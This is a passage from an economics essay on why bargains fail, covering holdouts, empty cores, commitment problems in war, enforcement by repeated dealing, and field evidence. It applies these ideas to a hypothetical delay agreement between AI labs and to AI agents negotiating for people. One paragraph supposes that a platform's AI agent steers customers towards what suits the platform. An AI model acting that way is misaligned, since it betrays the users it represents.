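However, the clause may not be credible. If one lab refuses to join, the other two would still gain 0.25 each by going ahead without it, so they will be tempted to drop the clause, and the lab that refused may be counting on that. A threshold of two would be credible but add nothing, because one lab would never pay for the safeguard alone. So a clause that requires more labs than the smallest group that would gain from going ahead needs enforcement, such as a law that prevents members from going ahead before enough labs have joined.

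The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, shows another danger. Its rule for taking effect stopped Russia from free riding, but also let it seek concessions in return for ratifying. The treaty needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36 percent, pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 percent. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Vladimir Putin publicly linked the two matters, and Russia ratified the treaty later that year.

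### Holdouts

A free rider stays out because the deal will go ahead anyway, whereas a holdout knows the deal needs it and refuses to join in order to get a larger share.

Suppose lab A needs several rivals to wait, and the delay is useless to A unless all of them do. The rivals lose nothing by waiting. The whole delay is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to A, with every value equally likely, and only A knows the amount. The rivals name their prices at the same time. With n rivals, each rival's best price is 1/(n + 1) if the others also name that price.

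| Rivals whose consent A needs | Total price | Chance of a deal | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 36% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 19% |

Each rival asks for less as n rises, but the total goes up. A rival that raises its price also puts the others' payments at risk, and it has no reason to take that into account. Setting prices separately therefore hurts the rivals as well as A. If four rivals asked for a joint price of 0.5 and shared it equally, each would expect 0.0625, compared with 0.04 when they set prices separately.

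Property developers have this problem when they need adjoining plots of land from many owners. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (Kominers and Weyl, 2012) argues that no procedure can solve it while fully respecting each owner's right to refuse. Governments often respond with eminent domain, the power to force a sale, but this can lead to projects that are wasteful or unfair to the owners. In related work, Kominers and Weyl propose a compromise in which the owners decide jointly whether to sell and divide the price by shares fixed in advance. Owners then can't get a larger share by refusing, but some may have to sell for less than their plots are worth to them.

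Kominers and Weyl also consider when competition can prevent holdouts instead. If a developer could use any of several sites, an owner who asks for too much loses the sale. The same would be true of a rival who asked for too much if A needed any four of its five rivals to wait.

### Coalitions that never settle

A group can also fail to settle on an agreement because smaller groups within it keep finding better deals. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in 1981 with two factories, one small and one large, whose smoke raises the costs of a laundry. Nobody has private information and bargaining is free. On their own, the small factory earns $3,000, the large one $8,000 and the laundry $24,000.

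| Who makes an agreement | Their joint profit | Profit of the firm left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | $35,000 |
| Both factories | $15,000 | $24,000 | $39,000 |
| Small factory and laundry | $31,000 | $8,000 | $39,000 |
| Large factory and laundry | $36,000 | $3,000 | $39,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | – | $40,000 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close, which leaves the laundry earning $40,000. If the factories have the right to pollute, the laundry has to pay them to close, so the three firms must agree on how to divide that money. To keep any pair from breaking away, the two factories must get at least $15,000 between them, the small factory and the laundry at least $31,000, and the large factory and the laundry at least $36,000. These amounts add up to $82,000 and count every firm twice, so a stable division would take at least $41,000, which is more than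 the $40,000 available. Economists call the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by itself the core, and in this case the core is empty.

Suppose the three agree on $4,750 for the small factory, $9,750 for the large one and $25,500 for the laundry. The large factory and the laundry get $35,250 between them but could make $36,000 as a pair, so they leave the agreement. The small factory, left with $3,000, then offers one of them a better deal. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would go on recontracting forever.

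Whether the bargain is stable depends on the default right. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) explain in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* that the instability disappears if the factories are liable for the smoke. The smoke costs the laundry $16,000, and the factories can offer at most $15,000 for permission to continue, so they close and the laundry keeps everything.

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion. He followed the cycle of two-party deals for six rounds, with each pair splitting its gain equally. The firms' average profits settled at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333, each less than the firm would earn under the original three-way deal. Since the firms can foresee this, they have a reason to make that deal and stay in it.

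He also thought it odd that the firms in the example could leave their contracts whenever they liked. He proposed a penalty clause under which a factory that reopened would pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and if the laundry made a separate deal with one factory, it would pay the other $20,000. With these penalties, nobody would gain by leaving.

This doesn't explain why the large factory and the laundry would sign the three-way contract when they could sign a binding contract with each other and take $36,000. But even if they signed the two-way contract, the three firms together would be making $39,000 and could make $40,000. All three could then agree to let the small factory join and share the extra $1,000. So if contracts bind, an empty core mostly makes it hard to predict who gets what. Guzzini and Palestrini show that damage to a firm's reputation can have the same effect as a penalty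 clause. If breaking agreements makes future ones costly enough, any pair that forms will later include the third firm, and the three will stay together, but the first pair isn't guaranteed to form.

Aivazian and Callen later showed that the core is more likely to be empty if the cost of negotiating an agreement rises steeply with the number of members, and less likely if that cost is fixed. In the laundry example, a fee of $2,000 per contract, however many firms sign it, would make the two-firm deals unattractive enough for the three-firm deal to hold.

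Examples like this one may not be common. *The Coase Theorem, the Nonempty Core, and the Legal Neutrality Principle* (Crettez, 2019) puts the probability that a three-party case has a stable division at 5/6, if each pair's gain is drawn at random between zero and the gain from the full agreement. Real cases aren't random draws, but the same condition applies to them. The core is empty only if the pairs can get, on average, more than two-thirds of the full gain without the third party.

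Medema and Zerbe think Coase's reply successfully defends his theorem, and Ellingsen and Paltseva add that a theory's inability to predict the outcome doesn't mean it predicts failure. Both points seem fair, as long as somebody can enforce the penalties. A court can do that when the three parties are laundries and factories in one city, but three governments would need some other reason to believe each other.

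## Testing whether promises will be kept

Suppose labs A and B agree on a price of 0.4 for the six-month delay, but no court will enforce the contract. If A pays at the start, B can keep the money and begin training the next day, which leaves it 0.3 better off than if it had waited. If payment is due at the end, A can benefit from the delay and then refuse to pay. Both labs expect this, so neither will go first, and they lose the surplus of 0.2. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone prefers today fails because a party will later gain by breaking it.

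Because governments have no court above them, much of the theory comes from the study of war.

### Why a costly fight is a puzzle

War is expensive, so two states that expect a particular result from it should be able to agree on a similar settlement in advance and save the cost. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. In his example, two states can divide $100 however they like, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

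Hidden information is one possible obstacle. If both states are certain that they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division can satisfy them both. They could try to correct the mistake by talking, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

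States might also fight over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon accepts this explanation in principle but doubts that it matters much, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another, or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that it isn't a separate explanation, because the underlying obstacle is that states can't commit to a peaceful way of deciding who gets the object. If the $100 were a single indivisible object, the states could toss a coin for it, and each would expect $50, which is better than the $30 it expects from war. But the loser of the toss would have nothing and could still expect $30 from war, so, as Clifton also points out, it would have no reason to concede unless an earlier commitment bound it.

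That leaves hidden information and commitment. The two can occur together, but hidden information doesn't explain long wars well, since after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength. It also doesn't explain the start of the Second World War well. According to Powell, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted, whereas in the standard models of hidden information, states that fully understood each other would make a deal.

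### When power shifts too quickly

Powell shows that commitment problems cause war when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose two states share a prize that is worth 1 each year, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes all the future prizes together worth 9 today. One state is declining. It would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10 percent chance from next year onwards. The winner takes the current prize and all the later ones, and a war costs each side 5 percent of what is at stake. (In Powell's version, war destroys part of the prize instead, but the reasoning is the same.)

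If the declining state fights now, it expects

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5.

To prevent a war, the rising state has to offer at least this much. It can hand over the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of the future, but next year it could get 0.9 × 9 − 0.45 = 7.65 by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise to accept less than that. At most 9 − 7.65 = 1.35 is left for the declining state. The best peace it can count on is therefore worth

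1 + 1.35 = 2.35,

and it attacks while it still can. Both states know all the numbers, and both would be better off splitting every prize equally, which would give them 5 each. But once the rising state was stronger, it would stop sharing equally. As Fearon puts it, the declining state doesn't have to fear an attack. It only has to fear the peace it will be offered later.

Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace. Here, the amount the rising state can secure by fighting increases from 4.5 to 7.65, a shift of 3.15. Peace saves only 1, the two states' combined losses from a war.

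A slower shift is less dangerous. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 percent in five equal annual steps. The rising state can hand over almost the whole prize each year while it is catching up. These concessions, together with what it can credibly promise for later, are worth up to about 4.9 to the declining state, which is enough to prevent a war. If the same fall takes four years, the total is only about 4.4, which is slightly too little.

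The rising state could also choose to grow less. If it kept the declining state's chance of winning from falling below about 34 percent, peace would be possible, and the rising state would get 5.5 instead of the 4.5 it expects from a war now. Fearon notes that the European powers once had a practice of this kind, called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too.

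Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which bargaining over land never leads to war if each small piece changes the military odds only slightly. War becomes a danger when one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes them suddenly. In Powell's version, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, the odds must jump by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain.

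An advantage to striking first works in a similar way. Suppose that in the $100 example, a surprise attack succeeds 75 percent of the time. Each state can then expect 75 − 20 = $55 from attacking first, so the two states need at least $110 between them to stay peaceful, but there is only $100 to divide. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of possible deals and make other problems harder to solve.

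Peace can also fail because deterrence is too expensive. If the two states stayed equally strong but each had to spend more than 0.05 a year to deter the other, peace would be worth less than 4.5 to each of them. Both would then prefer to fight once, if the winner could disarm afterwards. President Eisenhower raised a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Anyone who proposes permanent inspections should count their cost in the same way.

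Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise theories of this kind for not explaining how a war could solve the commitment problem without destroying one side. This is a gap in the theory of how wars end, but it matters less for judging whether a peaceful agreement would hold.

### Why the powerful can't sell their power

Commitment problems also arise within a country. Courts can enforce contracts between citizens, but they can't easily enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, asks why a ruler whose policies keep a country poor doesn't accept a payment to change them. Better policies would produce enough wealth to make both the ruler and the citizens richer, so Coase's argument seems to imply they should make a deal.

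A deal between the ruler and the citizens is hard to reach because neither side can make a believable promise. If the ruler stays in power, he can't bind himself not to seize what the citizens produce. If he steps down in return for a pension, the citizens will control the state, and nobody can force them to keep paying. A lab or government that leads in AI has a similar reason to be careful about trading its lead for future benefits, because without the lead it may be unable to make others provide them.

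An invented example shows when a ruler can be trusted anyway. Suppose the citizens can produce 1 a year in the open, or hide their work and produce less. They will accept a tax of up to 0.2 before they start to hide it. The ruler can collect 0.2 every year, or seize the whole 1 once and get nothing from them afterwards. With a discount factor δ, he will keep to the tax if

0.2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means that δ must be at least 0.8. A ruler with a factor of 0.9 passes this test. But if he also has a 15 percent chance of losing power each year, his effective factor is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and he will seize everything. The citizens expect this and hide their work. In Acemoglu's model, then, rulers who are afraid of losing office are worse partners.

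If the ruler can't be trusted with the full output, the citizens may have to produce less so that he has less to seize. Acemoglu finds that taxes that discourage work can be useful for this reason.

One of Acemoglu's examples is Korea, where North and South had about the same income per person in 1950, but the South's was about ten times as high fifty years later. He accepts that the North's leaders may have believed in their policies at first. He argues that by the 1980s or 1990s they could see the policies had failed, but kept them because they benefited from the system. This fits his theory, although one country's history can't show that a better deal failed for lack of commitment rather than for some other reason. *The Political Coase Theorem* provides more direct support from a laboratory experiment, in which groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves,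 even if using them meant redistributing political power.

### Promises kept by the threat of ending the deal

The ruler who passed the test kept his promise because breaking it would have cost him future income. Two labs, or two governments, can rely on the same motive if they expect to deal with each other for a long time.

Suppose two labs agree to hold back from month to month. Each gets 3 a month while both comply. A lab that cheats gets 5 a month until the other finds out, k months later. The agreement then collapses, and each lab gets 1 a month from then on. With a monthly discount factor δ, complying forever is worth

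3 / (1 − δ),

and cheating is worth

[5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ] / (1 − δ),

where the first term is the income before discovery and the second is the income after it. Complying is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

δ has to be at least 0.5 if cheating is detected after one month, and at least 0.84 if detection takes four months, because the cheat collects its extra 2 a month for longer and is punished later.

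As with the insecure ruler, the discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end for some unrelated reason. If labs value next month's payoff at 95 percent of this month's and see a 10 percent chance each month of such an ending, their discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which only just passes the four-month test.

A known end date is a more serious problem. If both labs know that the agreement expires in December, neither will lose anything later by cheating in December. Each therefore expects the other to cheat then, whatever happens in November, so neither has a reason to comply in November either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. So the threat of ending the relationship can't protect a single six-month delay unless the labs expect to make other deals afterwards.

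The threat also fails if the victim can't carry it out. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live as neighbours, the threat of retaliation can't deter either of them, because a dead man can't retaliate. The labs' agreement can fail in a less extreme case. If the cheat gets so far ahead before anyone notices that it gets 3 a month or more after the agreement collapses, no discount factor is high enough to deter it. This is the main worry about hidden capabilities in a race between two labs.

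### Making cheating less attractive

The condition for any payoffs of this kind is

δᵏ ≥ (cheating − complying) / (cheating − collapse).

So there are several ways to make an agreement safer. The table starts from the four-month case and changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Lowest monthly discount factor |
|---|---|
| Cheating comes to light after 4 months | 0.84 |
| It comes to light after 2 months | 0.71 |
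| It comes to light after 1 month | 0.50 |
| Inspectors have a 25% chance of finding it each month | 0.80 |
| After 4 months, but cheating pays 4 instead of 5 | 0.76 |
| After 4 months, and the cheat loses a deposit of 5 | 0.79 |

Faster detection has the largest effect here. An agreement between the United States and China, for example, would depend heavily on how soon each could notice a forbidden training run. Unpredictable inspections also help a little. If inspectors have a 25 percent chance of discovering cheating each month, it lasts four months on average, but it might be caught in the first month, and earlier punishment deters more.

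Smaller steps help if they limit what a cheat can gain at once. If A pays B for the six-month delay in monthly instalments of about 0.07, B can cheat A out of only one instalment. Making the whole agreement smaller doesn't help. If the labs restrict themselves half as much, so that complying yields 2 and cheating yields 3, the condition is still δᵏ ≥ 1/2, because the benefit of the agreement shrinks along with the gain from cheating. Small steps are impossible when A needs all six months for a single test.

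With a deposit, a lab that cheats loses money immediately, in addition to the slower loss from the collapse. The figure in the table assumes that the deposit earns interest, so a lab that complies loses nothing by making it. A neutral party has to hold the deposit, because if A held B's deposit, A would have a reason to accuse B of cheating even if B had complied.

An escrow agent, a third party that holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions, could solve the delay contract's original problem without repeated dealings. A pays 0.4 to the agent, who gives it to B after six months or returns it to A if B starts early. A can no longer refuse to pay, and B waits because it collects 0.4 for a delay that costs it 0.3. B would still start early if its remaining cost rose to 0.45, even if the full delay was worth 0.5 to A. A larger deposit from B would prevent this. The agent could also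 hold some of the chips B needs for the run, so that B couldn't start without asking for them back.

All this works only if the escrow agent can tell whether B has started and is strong enough to keep what it holds. A court can protect the agent from a company, but a powerful government might take back the property it handed over. Clifton describes an alternative for advanced AI systems, which might commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. But AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build such successors.

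### When both sides would rather forgive

The calculations so far assume that the labs never cooperate again after someone cheats. But once the cheating is discovered, each lab would get 1 a month without cooperation and 3 a month if they started again, so the victim will be tempted to accept an apology. If the cheat expects this, the threat to end cooperation for good won't deter it.

Suppose the labs return to the agreement after a punishment of n months. A lab that cheats gains 2 a month for k months, then loses 2 a month for the n months of punishment. Since later losses count for less, the punishment has to last longer than the cheating did, however patient the labs are. If cheating takes four months to detect, a four-month punishment is never enough. An eight-month punishment deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.89, compared with 0.84 when the collapse is permanent. Slow detection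 is therefore even more harmful when the parties are likely to forgive each other.

A punishment works better if the victim wants to carry it out. Suppose cheating is discovered after one month, and a lab that holds back while the other doesn't gets 0 that month. The labs could agree that a cheat must hold back alone for one month before both hold back again. The cheat gains 2 in the month it cheats and loses 3 in the next, so it is deterred if δ is at least 2/3. If both labs suffered for that one month instead, the cheat would lose only 2, which is too little to deter it at any δ below 1.

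The victim gets 5 instead of 3 during the month of punishment, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheat will accept the punishment if it values the restored agreement enough, and in this example a discount factor of only 1/3 is sufficient. Monetary compensation can work the same way if the cheat can afford it and the labs agree on the amount before anyone cheats.

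## Estimating the loss: evidence from experiments, markets and AI negotiators

Theory can show that a bargain may fail, but it gives little idea of how much people usually lose. To measure the loss, economists have to compare the deals people made with the deals they should have made, which requires knowing what each deal was worth to both sides. Experimenters can choose those values in a laboratory, but researchers studying real markets have to infer them from people's offers.

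### Bargaining in the laboratory

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran an early test of Coase's claim in 1982. Pairs of students who knew each other's payoffs had to pick one outcome from a list, and a coin toss gave one of them the right to choose alone. In the best-known case, the winner could take $12 and leave the other student with nothing, while a different outcome gave them $14 to share. Most pairs chose the $14, as Coase would expect, but they usually split it equally, so the winner got $7 instead of the $12 they could have taken alone. The right to choose alone therefore doesn't always give its holder as much leverage as theory predicts. In a follow-up experiment, students who had earned the right by winning a game kept more of the money.

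In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found a greater reluctance to trade. They gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let everyone trade. Since chance decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but no round of trading produced more than four sales. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, and the typical buyer would pay less than $3. When the students traded tokens with a fixed cash value instead, they traded about as often as expected.

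Like the doctor's two prices for quiet, the mug results are evidence against the invariance claim more than the efficiency claim. The token results suggest that a lab that cares only about the money from an early start would sell its place fairly readily, though a lab whose staff feel that the launch belongs to them might not.

In these experiments, each side knew how much money was at stake for the other. When that information is hidden, sealed bids capture at most 84 percent of the possible surplus in the uniform version of the delay contract, but people who talk first can exceed such limits. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that players who communicated before bidding were more efficient than in any equilibrium, especially if they met face to face. They did so by settling on a single price that reflected both players'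 values. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence before the same kind of bids, and attributed the improvement to players disclosing information to each other and reciprocating.

This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that people misreport whenever they gain by it. Many people don't, at least for small sums. Suppose B asks for exactly its true cost and the delay is worth 0.5 to A. A expects to gain 0.0625 if it bids 0.5, and 0.083 if it bids 0.33. If these figures are in billions of dollars, the lower bid earns A an extra $21 million on average. In an experiment where values run from $0 to $10, it would earn A about 21 cents more, which many people would give up to avoid deceiving someone they have just met.

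People can also be less honest than theory predicts. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, studied bargainers who receive a bonus for settling. With a large enough bonus, each does best by being honest whatever the other does, much as in the subsidised version of the delay contract. The bonus made bargaining more efficient, but people kept shading their bids even when they had nothing to gain by it. A government that subsidised honesty between labs would therefore also have to convince their negotiators that honesty was their best strategy.

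### Used cars

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* by Larsen (2020) separates the loss that hidden information makes unavoidable from the rest of the loss. It studies American wholesale auctions, where car dealers buy used cars from other dealers, rental companies and banks. Each seller sets a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below it, the highest bidder and the seller can take turns making offers. Larsen had records of about 265,000 such negotiations, including those that failed.

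The records don't show how much buyers and sellers valued each car. Larsen inferred buyers' values from the auction prices, and sellers' values from how they responded to the first offer, which is the auction price. A seller who accepts $7,000 must value the car at $7,000 or less, and one who breaks off the talks must value it at $7,000 or more. Many sellers make a counteroffer instead, so the method gives only a range for sellers' values, and his results are ranges too.

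The table shows Larsen's estimates for cars that dealers were selling. The gain is the buyer's value minus the seller's when they trade, averaged over all negotiations.

| Procedure | Average gain per negotiation | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know both values | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Best voluntary procedure | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| Seller makes a final offer | $2,344–4,999 | 63–80% |
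| Buyer makes a final offer | $1,776–4,332 | 27–61% |
| Actual haggling | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

Haggling loses $422 to $1,139 per negotiation compared with full information, or 17 to 23 percent of the possible gains. The loss is 12 to 20 percent for cars from rental companies, banks and other large owners. About 35 percent of the talks fail, and in roughly half to two-thirds of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

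The best voluntary procedure would lose only $9 to $59, at most about 2 percent of the gains. In the uniform version of the delay contract, the same unavoidable loss was 16 percent. The loss is smaller for cars because most sellers value theirs well below what the bidders would pay, so a sale is efficient more than 80 percent of the time. The best procedure would still miss some good deals, but mostly ones worth little.

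Larsen suggests several reasons for the rest of the loss. The traders may be in one of the many inefficient equilibria that haggling allows, or taking turns making offers may be a poor procedure even when people do it well. The ideal procedure may also be unusable, because it requires everyone to know how likely each value is and to understand why honesty is in their interest. He also says that many of these problems might disappear if the traders knew each other's values. So the extra loss is avoidable in principle, but hidden information still contributes a lot to it.

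According to the table, a simple rule letting the seller name a final price would recover most of the loss, but it would cut the buyer's average gain from about $830 to between $474 and $649. An auction house has to attract buyers as well as sellers, which may be why it lets them haggle.

Who takes part affects the loss even more than the procedure does. The buyer in these talks has just won an auction and so is usually keen to have the car. Larsen estimates that the loss would be 39 to 45 percent if the seller bargained with a randomly chosen buyer instead. The best procedure would still lose very little with such a buyer, so the auction is making up for inefficient bargaining by selecting a keen one.

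Mediators also make some difference to whether bargainers reach a deal. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that employees of an outside company mediated by phone. The best mediators were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than the weakest. They helped people agree faster, rather than urging them to keep going when they disagreed.

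### Offers on eBay

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2018), by Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis, uses about a hundred times as much data. It covers 25.4 million negotiations on eBay's American site in 2012 and 2013, between 4.7 million buyers and 1.2 million sellers, over items listed at up to $1,000. An eBay seller can list an item at a fixed price and also invite offers. At the time, each side could make up to three offers, and an offer lapsed after 48 hours.

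About 45 percent of these negotiations ended in a sale. The average opening offer was 61 percent of the list price, and the average agreed price was 73 percent. Rubinstein's model of fully informed bargainers predicts immediate agreement, but Backus and colleagues reported in the 2020 version that a third of the negotiations ended that way.

These figures don't show how efficient the bargaining was, because a buyer who offers $50 for a $95 camera and then gives up may never have valued it as much as the seller did. The 55 percent of talks that failed therefore can't be counted as a 55 percent loss. The data do show that buyers who chose slower shipping, a sign of patience, tended to get lower prices, as Rubinstein's model implies, and that experienced traders got better prices than beginners.

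Backus and colleagues also found that people often offered the midpoint between the two latest positions. The other side was more likely to accept the midpoint than some offers that would have given it more money. Offering the midpoint helps people agree, but it rewards whoever opens with the more extreme demand. If lab B first asks for 0.9 and A offers 0.3, the midpoint is 0.6, which is more than the delay is worth to A.

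When the item was cheap, buyers were more likely to pay the full price and sellers were more likely to accept the first offer, presumably because haggling over a few dollars wasn't worth the trouble. Backus and colleagues infer that each offer has a fixed cost, and they warn that laboratory experiments with small sums may be a poor guide to bargaining over large ones.

In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let people attach messages to their offers on the desktop version but not in the mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues compared the two in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* and estimated that messages reduced the rate of failed talks by 14 percent among people who used them because they had become available. The effect grew gradually as regular traders learned what to write. So talk helps in a real market as well as in the laboratory, though this study didn't measure how much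 surplus the extra deals created.

### From used cars to shared danger

It is tempting to apply Larsen's figures to the delay contract and conclude that the labs would lose about a fifth of the surplus. There are several reasons to expect a larger loss:

- Lab A can't hold an auction to find the lab that would give up its start most cheaply. It has to deal with whichever lab is about to train, so the estimate of 39 to 45 percent for a random buyer may be the closer comparison.
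- Car dealers bargain constantly and can learn from their mistakes. Two labs might negotiate a delay once.
- A buyer who has paid for a car gets the car. A has to trust B for six months.
- Larsen's method assumes private values, which is doubtful when B may have evidence of a shared danger.
- The data include only people who came to the table. They leave out deals that never began because the preparation cost one side more than its share.

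Losses to outsiders are a more serious omission. When a car sale fails, the two traders lose a profit and hardly anyone else is affected. In the earlier example where hospitals and banks needed the delay, the world was 0.9 worse off without a deal, but a study like Larsen's would record no loss because it would count only the two labs.

Some differences seem to favor the labs. If fixed costs discourage people from bargaining over small items, two labs with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake have good reason to negotiate thoroughly. Private information may also cause little loss if the delay is plainly worth far more than it costs. Loertscher and Marx suggest this may be true of hospitals and insurers buying supplies that they can't make themselves and that are always worth much more than they cost to produce. They suggest private information probably does matter in retail and media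 markets, where talks sometimes break down.

For two labs that would both clearly gain from a delay, a reasonable first guess is therefore an average loss of 20 to 40 percent of their joint surplus, though any single negotiation may succeed completely or fail. The estimate excludes broken promises, free riding by third parties, and harm to outsiders.

### Would AI agents make bargaining almost free?

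Some of these losses might shrink if software did the bargaining. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that advanced AI could remove most of the costs that stop people from making private deals. Work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day. If a child on your street has asthma, the residents' agents could charge diesel trucks a fee to drive through, and a truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. A neighbour on the way to hospital would go through free.

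In their chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect large savings. AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very little extra cost. They could also make some well-known procedures practical for the first time. For example, some methods of matching workers with employers require each person to rank thousands of options, which nobody has time to do but an agent might do from a written description.

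Savings like these would make some deals possible. In an earlier example, A stayed away from the talks because preparing for them would cost it 0.12 and its share of the surplus was only 0.1. If agents cut A's preparation cost to 0.02, A would join the talks. Agents might also recover some of the avoidable loss in Larsen's data, because they could follow a procedure that is too complicated for people.

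The other obstacles come mostly from what each party wants, and an agent that serves its owner well will pursue the same goals. The table roughly sorts the obstacles.

| Obstacle | What AI agents are likely to change |
|---|---|
| Finding the other parties | Much cheaper |
| Drafting a contract | Much cheaper, especially for routine deals |
| Monitoring | Cheaper where there are reliable records, but a hidden training run still has to leave some trace |
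| Misreporting of costs and values | Little, unless the agents can prove what they claim |
| Free riding | Contributions are easier to collect, but the motive to withhold them remains |
| Holdouts | Little, unless someone limits the right to refuse |
| Incompatible commitments | Possibly worse, if agents can commit faster and more firmly |
| Enforcement | Automated escrow for small payments, but no court above governments |

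Free riding is a good test of the idea. Suppose the delay is worth $100 to each of 10 million people, or $1 billion in total, and the labs are $0.1 billion short of a deal. Agents could find all 10 million people in seconds, and $10 from each would be enough. But one person's $10 makes almost no difference to whether B waits. An agent that represents its owner faithfully will therefore decline to pay, perhaps more reliably than the owner would.

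Krier expects agents to overcome this kind of problem by joining together. In his example, the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution. But the example assumes the residents already have the right to refuse the pollution. If the factory may pollute unless someone pays it to stop, each resident's agent would rather leave the payment to the other 9,999.

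Giving residents the right to refuse leads to the holdout problem, which Krier does discuss. He proposes that when homeowners negotiate with a developer, each one privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer at a common price. He says that overstating the figure can't raise a homeowner's payment and might prevent the sale. That is true for everyone except the homeowner with the highest figure, who sets the common price if all of them must agree. If that homeowner is honest, the price is only the minimum they would accept, so they gain nothing from the sale and overstating is worth the risk.

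Paying every homeowner the same price would also be expensive, even if everyone were honest. Suppose there are ten homeowners, each with a minimum price between $0 and $100,000, and the project is worth between $0 and $1 million to the developer, with every value equally likely. The project is worth more than the homeowners' combined minimums half the time. But the highest of the ten minimums averages about $91,000, and the developer would have to pay all ten homeowners that amount, so the project would go ahead only 9 percent of the time. If the developer instead paid each homeowner only their own minimum, they would all have a reason to overstate it.

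As a fallback for owners who demand too much, Krier proposes a regular tax on whatever price they claim. A group that vetoed a project would also have to compensate the people who lost by the veto. This could work by making refusal expensive, but somebody must have the power to collect the tax. It is a version of removing the right to refuse, one of the remedies for hidden information, and cheap negotiation contributes little to it.

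Making bargaining easier can even do harm. Shahidi and colleagues note that when AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. Similarly, if opening talks takes no effort, more labs may ask A to pay for postponing runs that they never much wanted. Delay could also become less useful as evidence. A lab that holds out for a high price shows that it has little to gain from settling, because a lab with more to gain would lose more by waiting. That inference weakens if labs lose almost nothing by holding out, and Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to negotiate for much longer than people do because their time costs so little.

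It is also unclear whose interests an agent would serve. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from agents that a platform lends to its customers. A platform's agent may work better on that platform, but it may also steer customers towards what suits the platform. A small government or a charity that wanted to negotiate with an AI developer might have to rent its agent from that developer or from a rival. Krier expects cheap agents for everyone and compares them to phones, which are no better for billionaires than for anyone else. But Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it gets, in which case the richer side could buy the better negotiator.

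Krier himself accepts several limits. He would leave the choice of who holds the default rights to existing law and democratic politics, and courts would still have to enforce the agents' contracts. He also grants that a ruler can break promises to citizens, though he hopes that public prices and automated audits would discourage this. He excludes catastrophic risks because someone who intends to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and he thinks the state should prohibit such acts. The delay contract falls in between, because Lab B is willing to bargain but the danger it creates may be one Krier would want the state to forbid rather than price.

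### What experiments with AI negotiators can measure

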